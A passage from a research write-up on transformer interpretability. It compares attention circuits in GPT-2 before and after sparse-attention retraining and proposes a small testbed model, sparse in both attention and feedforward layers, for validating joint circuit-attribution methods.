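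In GPT-2, 40–50% of the most important heads on the tasks with names and years were the same before and after retraining. How much this means depends on how many heads are compared, because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of ten heads out of 144 would share about 7%, while two random sets of 60 would share about 42%. The links agree much less than the heads. Only 5–10% of the retrained model's open links were among the strongest links of the same head in the original, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random.

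Even a larger overlap would not show that the retrained model's links explain the original GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict whether a circuit is faithful, and a recommendation to measure faithfulness directly. One could do so by running the original GPT-2 on the prompt about opposites with only the retrained model's links open. If it still output "small", those links would be enough for the original too; otherwise, the five pairs would explain only the retrained model.

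Draye and colleagues accept that the circuits differ. They aim to reorganise the computation into something simpler and don't claim to preserve the original circuit. The objection therefore matters only to someone who wants to explain the original model. A developer could instead use and explain the retrained model, accepting a slightly higher loss and somewhat slower attention. This is more realistic than using a weight-sparse model, because a model with seven billion parameters kept most of its ability when its attention was made sparse.

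### A testbed sparse in both parts

Researchers cannot use the retrained GPT-2 to test whether a joint account of attention and feedforward layers is correct, because its feedforward features come from a transcoder that may be wrong. The testbed model of Korznikov and colleagues has the opposite problem, because its feedforward neurons are known but each layer has eight ordinary attention heads. The missing experiment is to build a model with both TopK feedforward layers and gated attention links, so that researchers could check a joint method against a known answer.

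No published model seems to fill this role, although several come close. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google design that is sparse in both its feedforward layers and its attention. Trained with the recipe for Gemma 2, it nearly matches that model's quality with only 8% of its neurons active and each token attending to at most 256 others. It was designed for speed, and its limits are too loose for a testbed. Its share of active neurons is about 80 times that of the testbed model, and a limit of 256 tokens would have no effect on that model, which never processes more than 256 at once.

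Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025, *Self-Ablating Transformers*) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on TinyStories to be more interpretable, using gates that keep only the few most relevant neurons and attention heads in each layer. In the best case, a circuit for the task with two names shrank from 79 connections to 30, while perplexity rose from 5.73 to 6.58. But the gates switch whole heads on or off, so an active head can still read from everywhere. The gates also operate only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary dense one, with no list of active units to use as an explanation.

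Weight-sparse transformers constrain both kinds of layer too, but they limit the connections between units and not the number of positions a head reads.

Building the missing model should take little compute. Researchers could add gates to the 40 heads of the model that Korznikov and colleagues released and continue training on the same stories, with a target loss just above the present 1.466. In one version they would freeze the feedforward weights, so that each neuron keeps its key and value. In another they would train all the weights and then score the neurons again.

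The 40 heads have 2,200 possible links over the ten or so tokens of the prompt about hungry Jack. If 1% of them stayed open, there would be 22, few enough to test switching off each link and each of the 231 pairs. With at most 400 active neurons, one could map almost completely how information from "hungry" reaches the final "to". In the version with frozen feedforward weights, one could also test whether retraining preserves a mechanism by checking whether the 11 neurons that produced "eat" before retraining still do so afterwards.

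A joint method, such as transcoders combined with Lorsa, would then face three tests:

- Its feedforward features should match the known neurons, by the same cosine measure that Korznikov and colleagues used for transcoders and SAEs.
- It should assign influence to the open links and almost none to the closed ones.
- The features it names as the cause of a link should be the neurons whose removal closes that link.

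No current benchmark in natural language offers the third test, which concerns the part of attention that is hardest to explain. The gates make this test possible because each one depends on a single query and a single key. The design of Draye and colleagues would need one change, which is to apply the softmax only to the open links, so that a closed position could no longer affect the head through its share of the weight.

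The known answer would still be incomplete for attention. Gates fix which positions a head reads, but the queries, keys and values remain dense vectors, so one open link could carry several unrelated pieces of information. Two methods could find the same links but give different accounts of what passes through them. To settle that as well, the model would have to be trained from the beginning with heads as narrow as Lorsa's, each copying a single number in a single direction. It is unknown whether such a model could still write a coherent story, but testing this at five layers would take little computation.
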